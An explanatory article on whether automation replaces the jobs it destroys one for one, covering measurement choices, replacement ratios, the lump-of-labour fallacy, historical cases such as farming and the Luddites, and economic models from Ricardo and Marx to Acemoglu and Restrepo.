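# Does automation replace the jobs it destroys one for one?

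## What it would mean for lost jobs to be replaced one for one

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It removes some jobs and creates others in several ways, and people have long worried about the balance. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the fear its modern name, "technological unemployment", in 1930. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), and has practically none now, but far more Americans have jobs today than in 1950.

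Whether automation creates as many jobs as it destroys depends on four choices: what to count (tasks, jobs, hours or people), how widely to look (a firm, an occupation, an industry or a country), how long to wait, and what to assume would have happened without the automation. Under different choices, the same machine can be said to destroy ten jobs for each one it creates or to replace nearly all the jobs it destroys.

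### Unit, level, period and counterfactual

A task is one piece of work, a job is one position held by one person, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. Machines take over tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has since moved into radiology, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Radiologists are still in short supply, partly because the population is ageing. Chicago Booth Review calls reading a scan a task and radiology a job, which also includes checking findings against a patient's history, judging how urgent a case is and signing the report. Software has displaced people from some of these tasks, meaning that it now does work they once did, but there are hardly any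 lost jobs to replace.

Counting hours instead of jobs gives yet another result. If software takes over a tenth of the work of 100 clerks, it removes ten clerks' worth of hours, but the firm may dismiss ten people, shorten everyone's week, or find the clerks other work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) defines its own measure, a "net reinstatement ratio", in paid hours rather than number of workers.

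The level matters at least as much. Esposito and Zhang followed American payrolls from 1978 to 1998, the years in which the personal computer spread. Firms that already had employees before 1978 shed 5.69 million jobs over the period. Firms that took on their first employee in 1978 or later added 43.13 million. A researcher who watched only the older firms would have reported a shrinking economy, when the country as a whole gained some 37 million jobs. (Computers need not have caused either number.)

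A technology's effect on jobs can also look worse after one year than after ten, because losses tend to enter the records before gains do. A dismissal shows up in the payroll data at once, but a new business may run for a while on its founder's unpaid hours before it hires anyone.

The counterfactual is what employment would have been without the technology, which researchers have to estimate because nobody can observe it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), compares each firm that first used AI in 2023 with the employment path it was already on. By late 2025 the adopters had fallen behind their paths by 11% more than the non-adopters had. A firm that was on course to grow by 15% but grew by 4% would still be counted as having added jobs in a plain headcount. Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs* reports a similar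 estimate for the United States by Bonfiglioli, Crinò, Gancia and Papadakis, who found that AI lowered the employment rate in the average local labour market by 0.6 percentage points compared with a hypothetical case in which nobody adopted it.

### The replacement ratio

The replacement ratio is the number of jobs that exist because of a technology divided by the number it removed. One-for-one replacement means a ratio of 1. If the ratio is below 1, there are fewer jobs than there would have been without the technology, and if it is above 1, there are more.

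The ratio of new jobs to lost jobs depends heavily on which new jobs are counted. Suppose an insurance firm installs software and cuts 100 clerks. It hires 10 programmers to maintain the system, and the software supplier hires 15 people. Premiums fall, and customers spend what they save on meals out, house repairs and holidays, which supports 60 jobs in other industries.

| Where the counting stops | Jobs removed | Jobs created | Net change | Replacement ratio |
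|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 100 | 10 | −90 | 0.10 |
| The firm and its supplier | 100 | 25 | −75 | 0.25 |
| The whole economy | 100 | 85 | −15 | 0.85 |

All three ratios are correct, and the other choices change them too. If the 60 jobs elsewhere are half-time, the economy-wide ratio measured in hours is 0.55. If 20 of those 60 would have appeared anyway, the technology accounts for only 40 of them, and the ratio is 0.65. If customers take three years to notice and spend their savings, the ratio stays near 0.25 until they do.

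Economists use "reinstatement" for the appearance of new tasks in which people are still the cheaper or better choice, which would include at least some of the programmers' work. "Compensation effects" are the ways labour-saving technology raises demand for labour elsewhere, such as by lowering prices and raising incomes, and they account for the 60. Usage varies, and *Automation and Taxation* (2021) uses "reinstatement" for both new work inside the automating industry and the spillover into other industries.

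Most of the result depends on those 60 jobs, which are the hardest to see. A restaurant owner who takes on a waiter doesn't know that customers are buying the extra meals with money they saved on insurance. *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, gives a similar example in which AI makes routine legal work cheaper, clients spend the savings on restaurants or health care, and those businesses hire. The mechanism is sound, but only evidence can show how many jobs it creates in a given case, and few studies have looked. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of 127 studies, found 79 that looked at whether new technology creates jobs through reinstatement. Only 17 of the 79 also had findings on the gain in real incomes that is supposed to support jobs elsewhere.

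A ratio of jobs created to jobs lost depends on how each figure was obtained. ITIF compares about 119,900 jobs that AI created in 2024 with 12,700 layoffs to which it contributed, which implies a ratio above 9 to 1. But the layoff figure leaves out jobs that firms cut without laying anyone off. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates 29,000 to 46,000 new roles for 58,000 displaced positions by assuming that between 50% and 80% of lost jobs are replaced. Its authors chose that range as a "plausible bound" in light of earlier research and did not measure it.

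### What job totals and layoff lists leave out

Gross figures count jobs lost and jobs gained separately, and the net figure is the difference. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private workplaces in the United States that were opening or expanding added 7.8 million jobs between September and December 2025, while those that were closing or contracting lost 7.2 million, for a net gain of 593,000. About one in eighteen private-sector jobs disappeared in those three months, even though total private employment grew. These figures don't distinguish jobs lost to software from jobs lost to cancelled contracts or bankruptcies.

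Even the gross figures are partly net. The Bureau records only the overall change at each workplace, so if the invented insurer occupied a single building, the statistics would show a loss of 90 jobs rather than 100 clerk jobs lost and 10 programmer jobs added.

Rising total employment does not show that lost jobs were replaced one for one either, since population growth and other causes also add jobs. Suppose a technology removes a million jobs and creates 600,000, while a larger and older population adds two million more. Total employment rises by 1.6 million, but the replacement ratio is 0.6. In a recession, total employment can fall even when a technology has created more jobs than it removed.

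Total employment reveals little on its own, as recent American data show. According to figures in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the population aged 16 and over grew by about 1.2 million in the year to November 2026. The number of people in work would have had to rise by roughly 700,000 to keep its share of that population, but it fell by 123,000. The unemployment rate also fell, from 4.5% to 4.0%, because a million people left the labour force. The separate survey of employers, which counts jobs rather than people, showed an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the twelve months before November, including 30,000 in health care. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could each cite a figure from this release, but neither figure would isolate the effect of technology.

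Lists of layoffs can't show whether automation replaces the jobs it destroys. They omit the jobs created elsewhere, which makes automation look worse than it is, and the hiring that never took place, which makes it look better. Missing hires can account for nearly all of the lost jobs. In the Danish data, Bonin and colleagues found that the shortfall at AI-adopting firms came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, so a list of dismissals would have missed it. There is no reason to expect the two omissions to cancel out.

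### The lump of labour and the opposite mistake

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do leaves that much less for people. Economists first used the phrase against the idea that a shorter working day would share out jobs among the unemployed. It is now a standard reply to fears about AI. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that human wants have no fixed limit, so neither does the work of meeting them. Fortune (2026) describes the essay as the fullest version of a case that the firm's founders had been making for months. The firm has a stake in how people feel about AI, though that has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

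Paul Krugman's column *The Accidental Theorist* imagines a country that makes only hot dogs and buns, which people always eat together, with labour as the only input. Suppose it has 120 workers, and each can make one hot dog or one bun a day. Sixty work on each, and the country eats 60 complete hot dogs. Now a better method lets each hot-dog maker produce two a day. If everyone stays employed and there is still a bun for every hot dog, 40 people make 80 hot dogs and 80 people make 80 buns, so output rises by a third. The hot-dog trade has lost 20 jobs, a third of its workforce, but the bakeries have gained 20, which a study of the hot-dog trade alone would miss.

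The ratio in that story is 1 because everyone is assumed to stay in work. Without that assumption, other outcomes are possible. If people want only 60 hot dogs, 30 workers can make them, the bakeries need nobody new, and 30 people are idle. People who commit the lump-of-labour fallacy assume this outcome. If demand stops at 70, the hot-dog trade loses 25 jobs and the bakeries gain 10, for a ratio of 0.4. Showing that the amount of work is not fixed therefore rules out the claim that every automated job is a net loss, but it doesn't show that new jobs must equal lost ones, which is an equally common mistake. For the ratio to be 1, something has to raise demand to 80. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, a column that accepts the textbook argument over the long run, warns that governments and central banks may respond too slowly to disruption in the meantime.

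### Equal numbers of different jobs

Even if the insurance example had come out at exactly 1, with 75 jobs in restaurants and building firms instead of 60, the 100 clerks might still be out of work, because other people could have taken all the new jobs. The new jobs might also pay less or be in another city, and the programmers' jobs require training that most clerks lack.

In the United States since 1980, automation has reduced the number of machinists and cabinetmakers while the number of industrial engineers and operations analysts has grown, SciTechDaily reports from research by the economist David Autor and colleagues. In a count of total jobs, an extra engineer offsets a lost machinist, but few machinists can simply become engineers. More broadly, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2024), new kinds of work from 1980 to 2018 appeared mainly in high-paid professional and technical jobs and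 in low-paid cleaning, food service and personal care. Much of the work that machines took over was in middle-paid jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes one plausible future under AI in which new work does arrive, but the central problem is moving people from the old work to the new while the skills that employers pay for keep changing.

### Three views

Many economists, and most investors in AI, believe that new jobs eventually make up for the lost ones. Their reasoning, which Autor sets out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, is that automation replaces some labour but also makes the remaining labour more productive and raises output in ways that increase the demand for workers. The usual example is bank tellers, whose occupation survived the arrival of cash machines.

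Others accept all of those mechanisms but deny that anything makes the number of new jobs match the number lost. On this view, displacement and reinstatement are separate forces, and either can outpace the other for decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of American employment over the preceding thirty years to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Autor agrees that "there's no law these things have to be one-for-one balanced" (quoted in SciTechDaily), although he adds that every period so far has also created new work.

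The remaining view is that AI will end the replacement, regardless of what earlier machines did. *Myth* (2026), from the technology think tank RethinkX, grants that new tasks have always appeared but expects that pattern to end after perhaps another decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Elon Musk goes further, saying that even if AI turns out well, "probably none of us will have a job".

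## The case that new jobs replace the lost ones in time

Economists first made this case in the early nineteenth century, while English textile workers known as Luddites were smashing machinery. They based it on the compensation effects of new machines, and Karl Marx later called it the "compensation theory", according to *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization*. Vivarelli's *Innovation and Employment* describes and then criticises the strong form of the argument, in which market forces make up for all the labour that a new process saves. Most later defenders claim only that the new jobs come eventually and under certain conditions.

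### Five sources of new jobs

The most obvious new work is building and maintaining the machines. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in a passage Vivarelli quotes, wrote that machines "cannot be constructed without considerable labor", and he thought this labour would employ the people the machines displaced. But it could replace every lost job by itself only if making and running the machines took as much labour as they saved, and then few firms would want them. The insurer in the earlier example wouldn't have bought its software if it had taken 100 people on clerks' pay to write and maintain it. Machine makers can also automate their own workshops. A country that exports machines may do better, because some of the job losses then fall abroad.

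Lower prices are the second source of new jobs. When a better process cuts the cost of each unit, competition pushes firms to cut their prices, customers buy more, and firms need workers to supply them. This works only if firms compete, since otherwise they can keep the saving as profit, and only if customers respond strongly enough to the lower price. Food buyers did not respond strongly enough to preserve farm jobs. After the Second World War, output per hour on American farms rose by 5.7% a year but farm output rose by only 1.4%, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), so farms needed fewer people every year.

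A firm that keeps the saving as profit may invest it in new plant, which employs builders at first and operators later. David Ricardo made a version of this argument. In 1821 he surprised other economists by conceding that machinery could harm workers, because employers paid for it out of the same fund as wages. But he expected higher productivity to raise saving in the long run, and saving to raise the demand for labour (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*). Eighty years later the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called the capitalist who saves "fundamentally, the friend of labour", although he thought the inventor was often its enemy. Profits create jobs in this way only if owners invest them instead of hoarding them, and invest in something other than more labour-saving machines.

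The fourth source is higher income spent elsewhere, which accounted for the 60 jobs in the insurance example. Autor mentions restaurant meals, cleaning, haircuts and personal fitness, services that current technology neither replaces nor much improves and that people buy more of as they get richer. For this spending to create jobs, the people who gain the income have to spend it, which is less certain if most of it goes to a few owners of capital. Customers also must not cut back too much on these services as they become more expensive relative to factory goods. The elasticity of substitution between the fast-improving and slow-improving sectors must be no greater than one, meaning that a 1% rise in the relative price of services cuts the relative quantity bought by at most 1%. Finally, people have to keep wanting more, as they have so far. Autor calculates that an average American worker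 in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few people would choose to work that little for that income.

Fifth, new products can create jobs. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, in *New Technologies and Employment* (2025), distinguish process innovation, which can destroy jobs, from product innovation, which can lead to new firms and industries. Mokyr and colleagues argue that new products are a large part of why the Luddites' fears did not come true. The children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators, jobs that economists of the day had not foreseen. Cars put many blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but motels and fast-food restaurants then opened to serve motorists. A new product adds jobs overall if people buy it in addition to what they bought before, or if it takes more labour to make than what it replaces.

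Autor himself puts most weight on the tasks that machines leave to people. He borrows the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product needs many steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. If each of ten steps goes right 90% of the time, all ten go right about 35% of the time, and a worker who improves one step to 99% raises that figure by 3.5 percentage points. If machines have already brought the other nine steps to 99%, the same improvement adds 8.2 points, so automating those nine steps has more than doubled the value of doing the last one well.

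That helps workers who can do the tenth step. A builder who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will usually see his wages fall, and if plenty of people can drive one, newcomers will hold down the drivers' pay. The model also covers only the value of work, not the number of people who will be doing it.

### "Technology eliminates jobs, not work"

The best-known official statement of the optimistic view came from the National Commission, which Congress set up in 1964 in response to an American scare about automation. Unemployment had been about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and it then stayed above that level even at the peak of each business cycle. In 1961 TIME magazine warned in "The Automation Jobless" that the new industries had few openings for the unskilled workers whose jobs were disappearing. The commission's fourteen members included the economist Robert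 Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM.

The Commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its reasoning starts from a piece of arithmetic. Unemployment falls only when

growth of output > growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − rate at which hours per worker fall.

For the years after 1966, the Commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year, output per hour to grow by 2.8%, and hours to fall by a few tenths of a percent. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% even though productivity was still rising. Unemployment was 3.8% by the time the Commission published its report, according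 to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

This is good evidence that automation had not caused the unemployment of the late 1950s. It is weaker evidence that automation replaces the jobs it removes, because the inequality holds no matter what makes output grow. In the mid-1960s much of the extra demand came from a tax cut, and then from spending on the war in Vietnam, as the Commission acknowledged. Those years showed that a government can keep enough people in work while firms automate, provided it keeps demand growing.

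The Commission did not expect this to happen by itself. It called matching demand to productive capacity a "continuous obligation of economic policy". It also proposed a guaranteed minimum family income, and public jobs for people employers passed over even in good times. Five members, including Reuther, still complained that the report lacked urgency.

### Farm work and two centuries of alarms

Farming is the largest test of the theory so far. It employed 41% of the American labour force in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to strategy+business' *US Farms Still Feed the World But Farm Jobs Dwindle*. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) note that the share is still below 2%. The number of farmers and family members working on farms fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to about 2 million in 2000, according to government figures reported by Quartz (2026). If no new work had replaced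 those jobs, more than a third of the labour force would have been idle by 2000. Instead, the share of the population in paid work rose over the twentieth century, and Autor finds no long-run increase in unemployment.

The Commission's figures show the same thing over a shorter period. From 1947 to 1964, the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, while total employment rose by 21.7%, or more than 12 million jobs.

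Part of the rise in the employment rate came from women who moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. Statisticians count a restaurant cook as employed, but not someone who cooks for her own family. Some of the increase was therefore work that people had always done but were now paid for.

Meanwhile, people kept predicting that jobs would run out. Mokyr and colleagues cite Thomas Mortimer, who hoped in 1772 never to see saw mills because they would "exclude the labour of thousands". In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the US government's labour statistics, expected industry to go on displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them. Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* (1995) cited with approval a union leader's forecast that within thirty years, by 2025, as little as 2% of the world's labour force could produce everything people needed.

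The economist Sir James Steuart argued in 1767 that machines would cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly, and that even then it would be temporary. By the early twentieth century, most economists agreed that machines brought lasting benefits despite temporary harm. Mokyr and colleagues find no sign of large-scale technological unemployment even in the Industrial Revolution, and they think later writers have exaggerated the role of job losses to machines in the Luddite revolt. In Nottingham, where the riots began, the workers' main grievances were low wages and working practices.

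The employment record of the past two centuries is enough to reject the claim that labour-saving technology must lead to lasting mass unemployment. It doesn't establish that automation replaces jobs one for one, because growing populations, wider schooling, government management of demand and a shorter working week also affected the number of jobs.

The adjustment was also slow. British factories wiped out most handloom weaving and frame knitting within a generation of 1815, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that British wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30% above their level in the 1780s. Many estimates imply that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Slow wage growth doesn't prove that jobs were scarce, but it does mean that the adjustment could come too late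 to help the people displaced.

American farm workers with a decent education often did well, but too many others, in the Commission's words, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". The country also spent the first four decades of the twentieth century building a system of universal high schools, led by the farm states, so that farmers' children could do other work. Autor thinks this effort brought large benefits, but he describes such adjustments as "neither rapid, automatic, nor cheap".

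### Shorter hours

John Maynard Keynes was an early optimist about technological unemployment, but he did not expect new work to replace all the old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he defined it as unemployment that arises when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He put some of the blame on the banking system for keeping interest rates too high. He thought that within a few decades farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took.

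Keynes expected that within a hundred years people would satisfy their basic needs and lose interest in working to earn more. Most would still want something to do, so society would share out the remaining work, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Nearly everyone could then have a job even though machines had permanently reduced the total amount of work, so the replacement ratio might be 1 measured in jobs but would be far below 1 measured in hours.

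In the industrialised West, the average worker's hours fell from about 2,950 a year in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, according to figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison cited by Mokyr and colleagues. Keynes was extending a trend that his readers could see. The American manufacturing week shrank from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that pace it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015.

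As a rough estimate from the Commission's figures, shorter working hours account for a little under half of the growth in US employment between 1947 and 1964. Average annual hours fell by 8%, from 2,175 to 1,999, while employment rose by about 22%, so total hours worked rose by only about 12%. If the working year had stayed at its 1947 length, those hours would have filled only about 12% more jobs.

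That calculation probably overstates the effect, because it treats the total hours of work as fixed, which is the lump-of-labour assumption. If people had worked longer, they would also have earned and spent more, and their spending would have supported other jobs. Some of the fall in average hours came from people who chose part-time work, including some who might otherwise not have taken a job at all. Still, total hours rose, so work-sharing can't explain the whole post-war record. Average hours also fell by only 0.3% to 0.4% a year, while productivity in the private economy rose by 3.2%. President Johnson asked the Commission how long the working day, week and year should be, but its members could not agree.

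The extra leisure has not been shared out as Keynes hoped. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one. Part of the gap arose because less-educated people lost work altogether. Autor points out that people with time to spare still want things. They spend much of their leisure shopping, travelling and eating out, which gives other people work.

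## The case that nothing makes the two numbers match

Economists who hold the second view accept that automation lowers prices, raises incomes and leads to new products, but deny that these effects tend to create as many jobs as automation destroys. A firm buys a machine to cut its own costs. Whether new work appears elsewhere depends on what customers do with the money they save, what inventors think of and what investors will fund. Different people make these decisions for different reasons, so the number of jobs created can be larger than the number lost or far smaller. Autor made this point to MIT News in 2024, saying that "no law" keeps the two in balance, "although there's been no period where we haven't also created new work."

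### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he took it back in "On Machinery", a new chapter of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now wrote that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was not based on "prejudice and error".

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson think that events in the cotton trade changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. Many displaced spinners found new work quickly because all the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand. Then the power loom arrived, and no other booming trade needed the weavers. Their average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820.

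Counting jobs would not have revealed this, because the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000 over those years and total employment in cotton rose from 274,000 to 366,000, while average pay in the industry fell by almost half. Power looms can't explain the whole fall in wages, since Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and people had crowded into it during the good years. Still, Ricardo had seen machines enter one industry twice, with very different results for the workers.

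Ricardo's argument doesn't depend on cotton. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who farms and also manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which he uses to pay the year's wages. If the yearly wage is £25 (Ricardo doesn't give a figure), he employs 520 people. They produce necessities worth £15,000, of which £13,000 replaces the stock and £2,000 is profit.

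One year he sets half of his workers to build a machine while the other half carry on as before. At the end of it he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth only £7,500. With his buildings and tools, he owns £22,000 in all, and after taking his usual £2,000 he still has £20,000, so he is no poorer. But only £5,500 of that can pay wages, so the next year he can employ 220 people, and 300 lose their jobs.

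The owner loses nothing as long as the remaining workers and the machine produce at least £7,500 a year, enough to cover the workers' wages and his usual profit. If they produce £8,000, his profit rises by a quarter.

| | Before the machine | While building it | With the machine | With a better machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £8,000 |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |
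| People employed | 520 | 520 | 220 | 220 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,500 |

The better machine cuts output to little more than half what it was but makes the owner richer. Ricardo called total output the "gross produce" and the part that goes to profit and rent the "net produce". The number of people a country can employ depends on the gross produce, but owners choose machines to increase the net produce. He wrote that he had been mistaken earlier in assuming that the two always rise together.

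Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that if one country rejected it, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions come gradually and mostly use new savings. He also expected extra saving to rebuild the fund for wages soon. In the example, if an owner added his extra £500 to the wage fund every year, rather than spending it on something like furniture, he could take back 20 people a year and would need 15 years to re-employ all 300. If he also saved the usual 10% profit on the returning workers, it would take about ten years.

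Other economists objected that machines increase output. Nassau Senior, an Oxford professor, said Ricardo's proposition was wrong in the case Ricardo had supposed. He pointed out in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that production of cotton cloth for British consumption rose from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828, after the power loom came into use. His criticism of the example is fair, because few owners install a machine to produce less.

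It doesn't refute Ricardo's other case, in which output rises. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that the food that supports 50 of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would give him a bigger crop. He replaces the 50 men with horses and gains by it. The men find work only if his income grows enough for him to employ them too, perhaps in manufacturing or as servants.

In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, Samuelson (1988) proved that machinery can lower both wages and total output even when every market clears. His proof keeps Ricardo's assumption that the supply of labour adjusts until wages are at subsistence level, so the loss leads to a smaller population rather than unemployment. That assumption does not fit a modern economy, but the proof shows that Ricardo's logic was valid.

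### Marx's carpet factory

Some of Ricardo's successors still held a view he had given up, that a machine frees enough capital to re-employ the people it displaces. Marx, in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital* (1867), answered with the example of a carpet factory. Its owner pays 100 workers £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine. With that money tied up in the machine, none is left to rehire them. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have employed at most 16 of the 50. The dismissed workers also stop buying food and clothes, which can put the people who made those goods out of work too.

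The classical reply was that machines lower prices, which leaves customers with more to spend. Ishii (2019), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, credits the Scottish economist McCulloch with the fullest version of this argument. McCulloch wrote in 1830 that machines might force workers to change trades but usually increased the demand for labour.

The carpet factory example can test this reply. Suppose the machine lasts ten years, so that it costs £150 a year. Making the carpets then costs £1,350 a year less. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, they have £1,350 more to spend on other things, and the machine's makers have £150. But the 50 dismissed workers have £1,500 less to spend, so the makers of other goods sell about as much as before, and the 50 are still out of work.

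Displaced workers find work only if total spending holds up despite their lost wages. That takes more investment, more borrowing or a government that supports demand, as the National Commission urged in 1966. McCulloch relied on the "law of markets", the doctrine that production always generates enough demand to buy what is produced, but this is hard to reconcile with recessions. In the insurance example described earlier, the jobs lost because the dismissed clerks no longer buy meals must also be subtracted, unless the figure of 60 jobs in other industries already accounts for them.

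Marx conceded that machinery could increase employment in other industries. Cheap yarn had drawn people into weaving, and cheap cloth had created work for tailors. He denied that this was compensation, because the new jobs depended on new capital and went mostly to people other than the displaced workers. He also thought the new industries were small. The 1861 census of England and Wales counted 94,145 people in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways, compared with 642,607 in textile factories and 1,208,648 domestic servants. But those industries were young in 1861, so the count is weak evidence of how many people a new industry will eventually employ.

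### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Ricardo's argument depended on a fixed fund for wages, which few economists now believe in. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion without it. They treat production as a long list of tasks, some of which engineers know how to automate. Firms give each of those tasks to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper, and people do the rest.

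The displacement effect takes tasks away from workers and so reduces their share of an industry's income. The reinstatement effect adds new tasks for people and raises that share. Automation also cuts costs, which lets output grow, and a growing industry needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect, and it can also work through spending in other industries, as in the insurance example.

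The model measures the demand for labour by the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. For a single industry,

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added,

where value added is the industry's sales minus what it pays for materials and services. Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million, of which workers receive 60%. Automation cuts their share to 50%. If value added rises to $130 million, the wage bill goes up from $60 million to $65 million, and workers as a group gain even though machines have taken some of their tasks. If it rises only to $105 million, the wage bill falls to $52.5 million. Value added would have to grow by 20% for the wage bill to stay the same.

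For the whole economy, the decomposition is

change in the wage bill = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + reinstatement effect − displacement effect.

The composition effect arises when spending moves between industries that spend different shares of their income on pay, such as from oil refining to nursing homes. The substitution effect arises when wages rise or fall relative to the cost of capital and firms adjust how much labor and capital they use, without changing which tasks people do. The equation doesn't require the positive terms to equal the negative ones.

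Acemoglu and Johnson explain the same result by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. A machine that raises output raises the average output per worker. But firms hire based on how much one more worker would add, and automation can lower that marginal amount. A nearly fully automated warehouse may ship a lot per employee but gain very little from hiring another.

They also give conditions under which the gap doesn't hurt workers. If doubling every input doubles output, and the price of capital stays the same however much firms buy, higher output per worker brings higher wages. An optimist can reply that these conditions roughly hold over several decades, because people save more as they get richer and their savings pay for more capital. Ricardo hoped for much the same. This reply is the best argument against the second view within that view's own model, but it concerns the average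 wage in the long run, and a displaced worker can't learn from it how long that will take.

### So-so automation

In the model, mediocre machines can be worse for workers than excellent ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt but barely cheaper than the people it replaces.

Suppose a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour and can rent a self-checkout machine that does the same work for $19. The shop makes the switch and the cashier's job disappears, but there is only $1 an hour to pass on to customers or keep as profit. If the machine costs $4 an hour, the same job disappears and the saving is $16, which somebody can spend or invest. The displacement is identical in the two cases, and the productivity effect is sixteen times as large in the second. (Some of the $19 would pay people to build and repair machines, but in the model it mostly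 pays for capital that other firms could have used.)

Firms may even adopt machines that save money only because of taxes. If a government taxes wages more heavily than equipment, a machine that costs slightly more than a worker before tax can cost less after it. Acemoglu and colleagues have argued that the American tax system favours capital in this way. *Automation and Taxation* found that tax rates on labour and capital stayed roughly constant over a decade in most of the 19 European countries it covers. Changes in tax are therefore unlikely to have driven automation there, although a constant bias towards capital could still encourage it.

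So-so automation replaces workers but raises productivity only a little. It complicates the usual debate because both enthusiasts and pessimists tend to assume that the machines will be very good. A company that replaces its telephone staff with a poor automated service removes jobs without making anyone much richer. Creating jobs on the scale that optimists describe would take large gains in productivity.

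### American estimates since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo used their decomposition to estimate each effect in the United States as an average annual change in the wage bill per capita.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Displacement and reinstatement combined | −0.01% | −0.35% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
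| Total growth of the wage bill | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Displacement and reinstatement diverged after 1987, which counts against the idea that something keeps them in line. For forty years after the Second World War, they had been almost exactly equal. Then displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, and over thirty years the difference reduced the demand for labour by about 10%. Productivity growth also slowed, so it made up for less of the loss. The wage bill still grew in both periods.

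Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement from labour's share of income in each industry, not from counts of jobs. Dividing reinstatement by displacement gives a ratio that fell from 0.98 to 0.5, but this is not the share of destroyed jobs that were replaced. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) also went beyond this evidence when it summarised the research as showing that automation had destroyed more jobs than it created over three decades.

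They took the change in each industry's labour share and removed the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, assuming that a 1% rise in the cost of labour relative to capital leads firms to use 0.8% less labour relative to capital. They attributed the rest to changes in tasks and averaged it over five years. They recorded a negative average as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. They then added up the results across industries, giving larger industries more weight.

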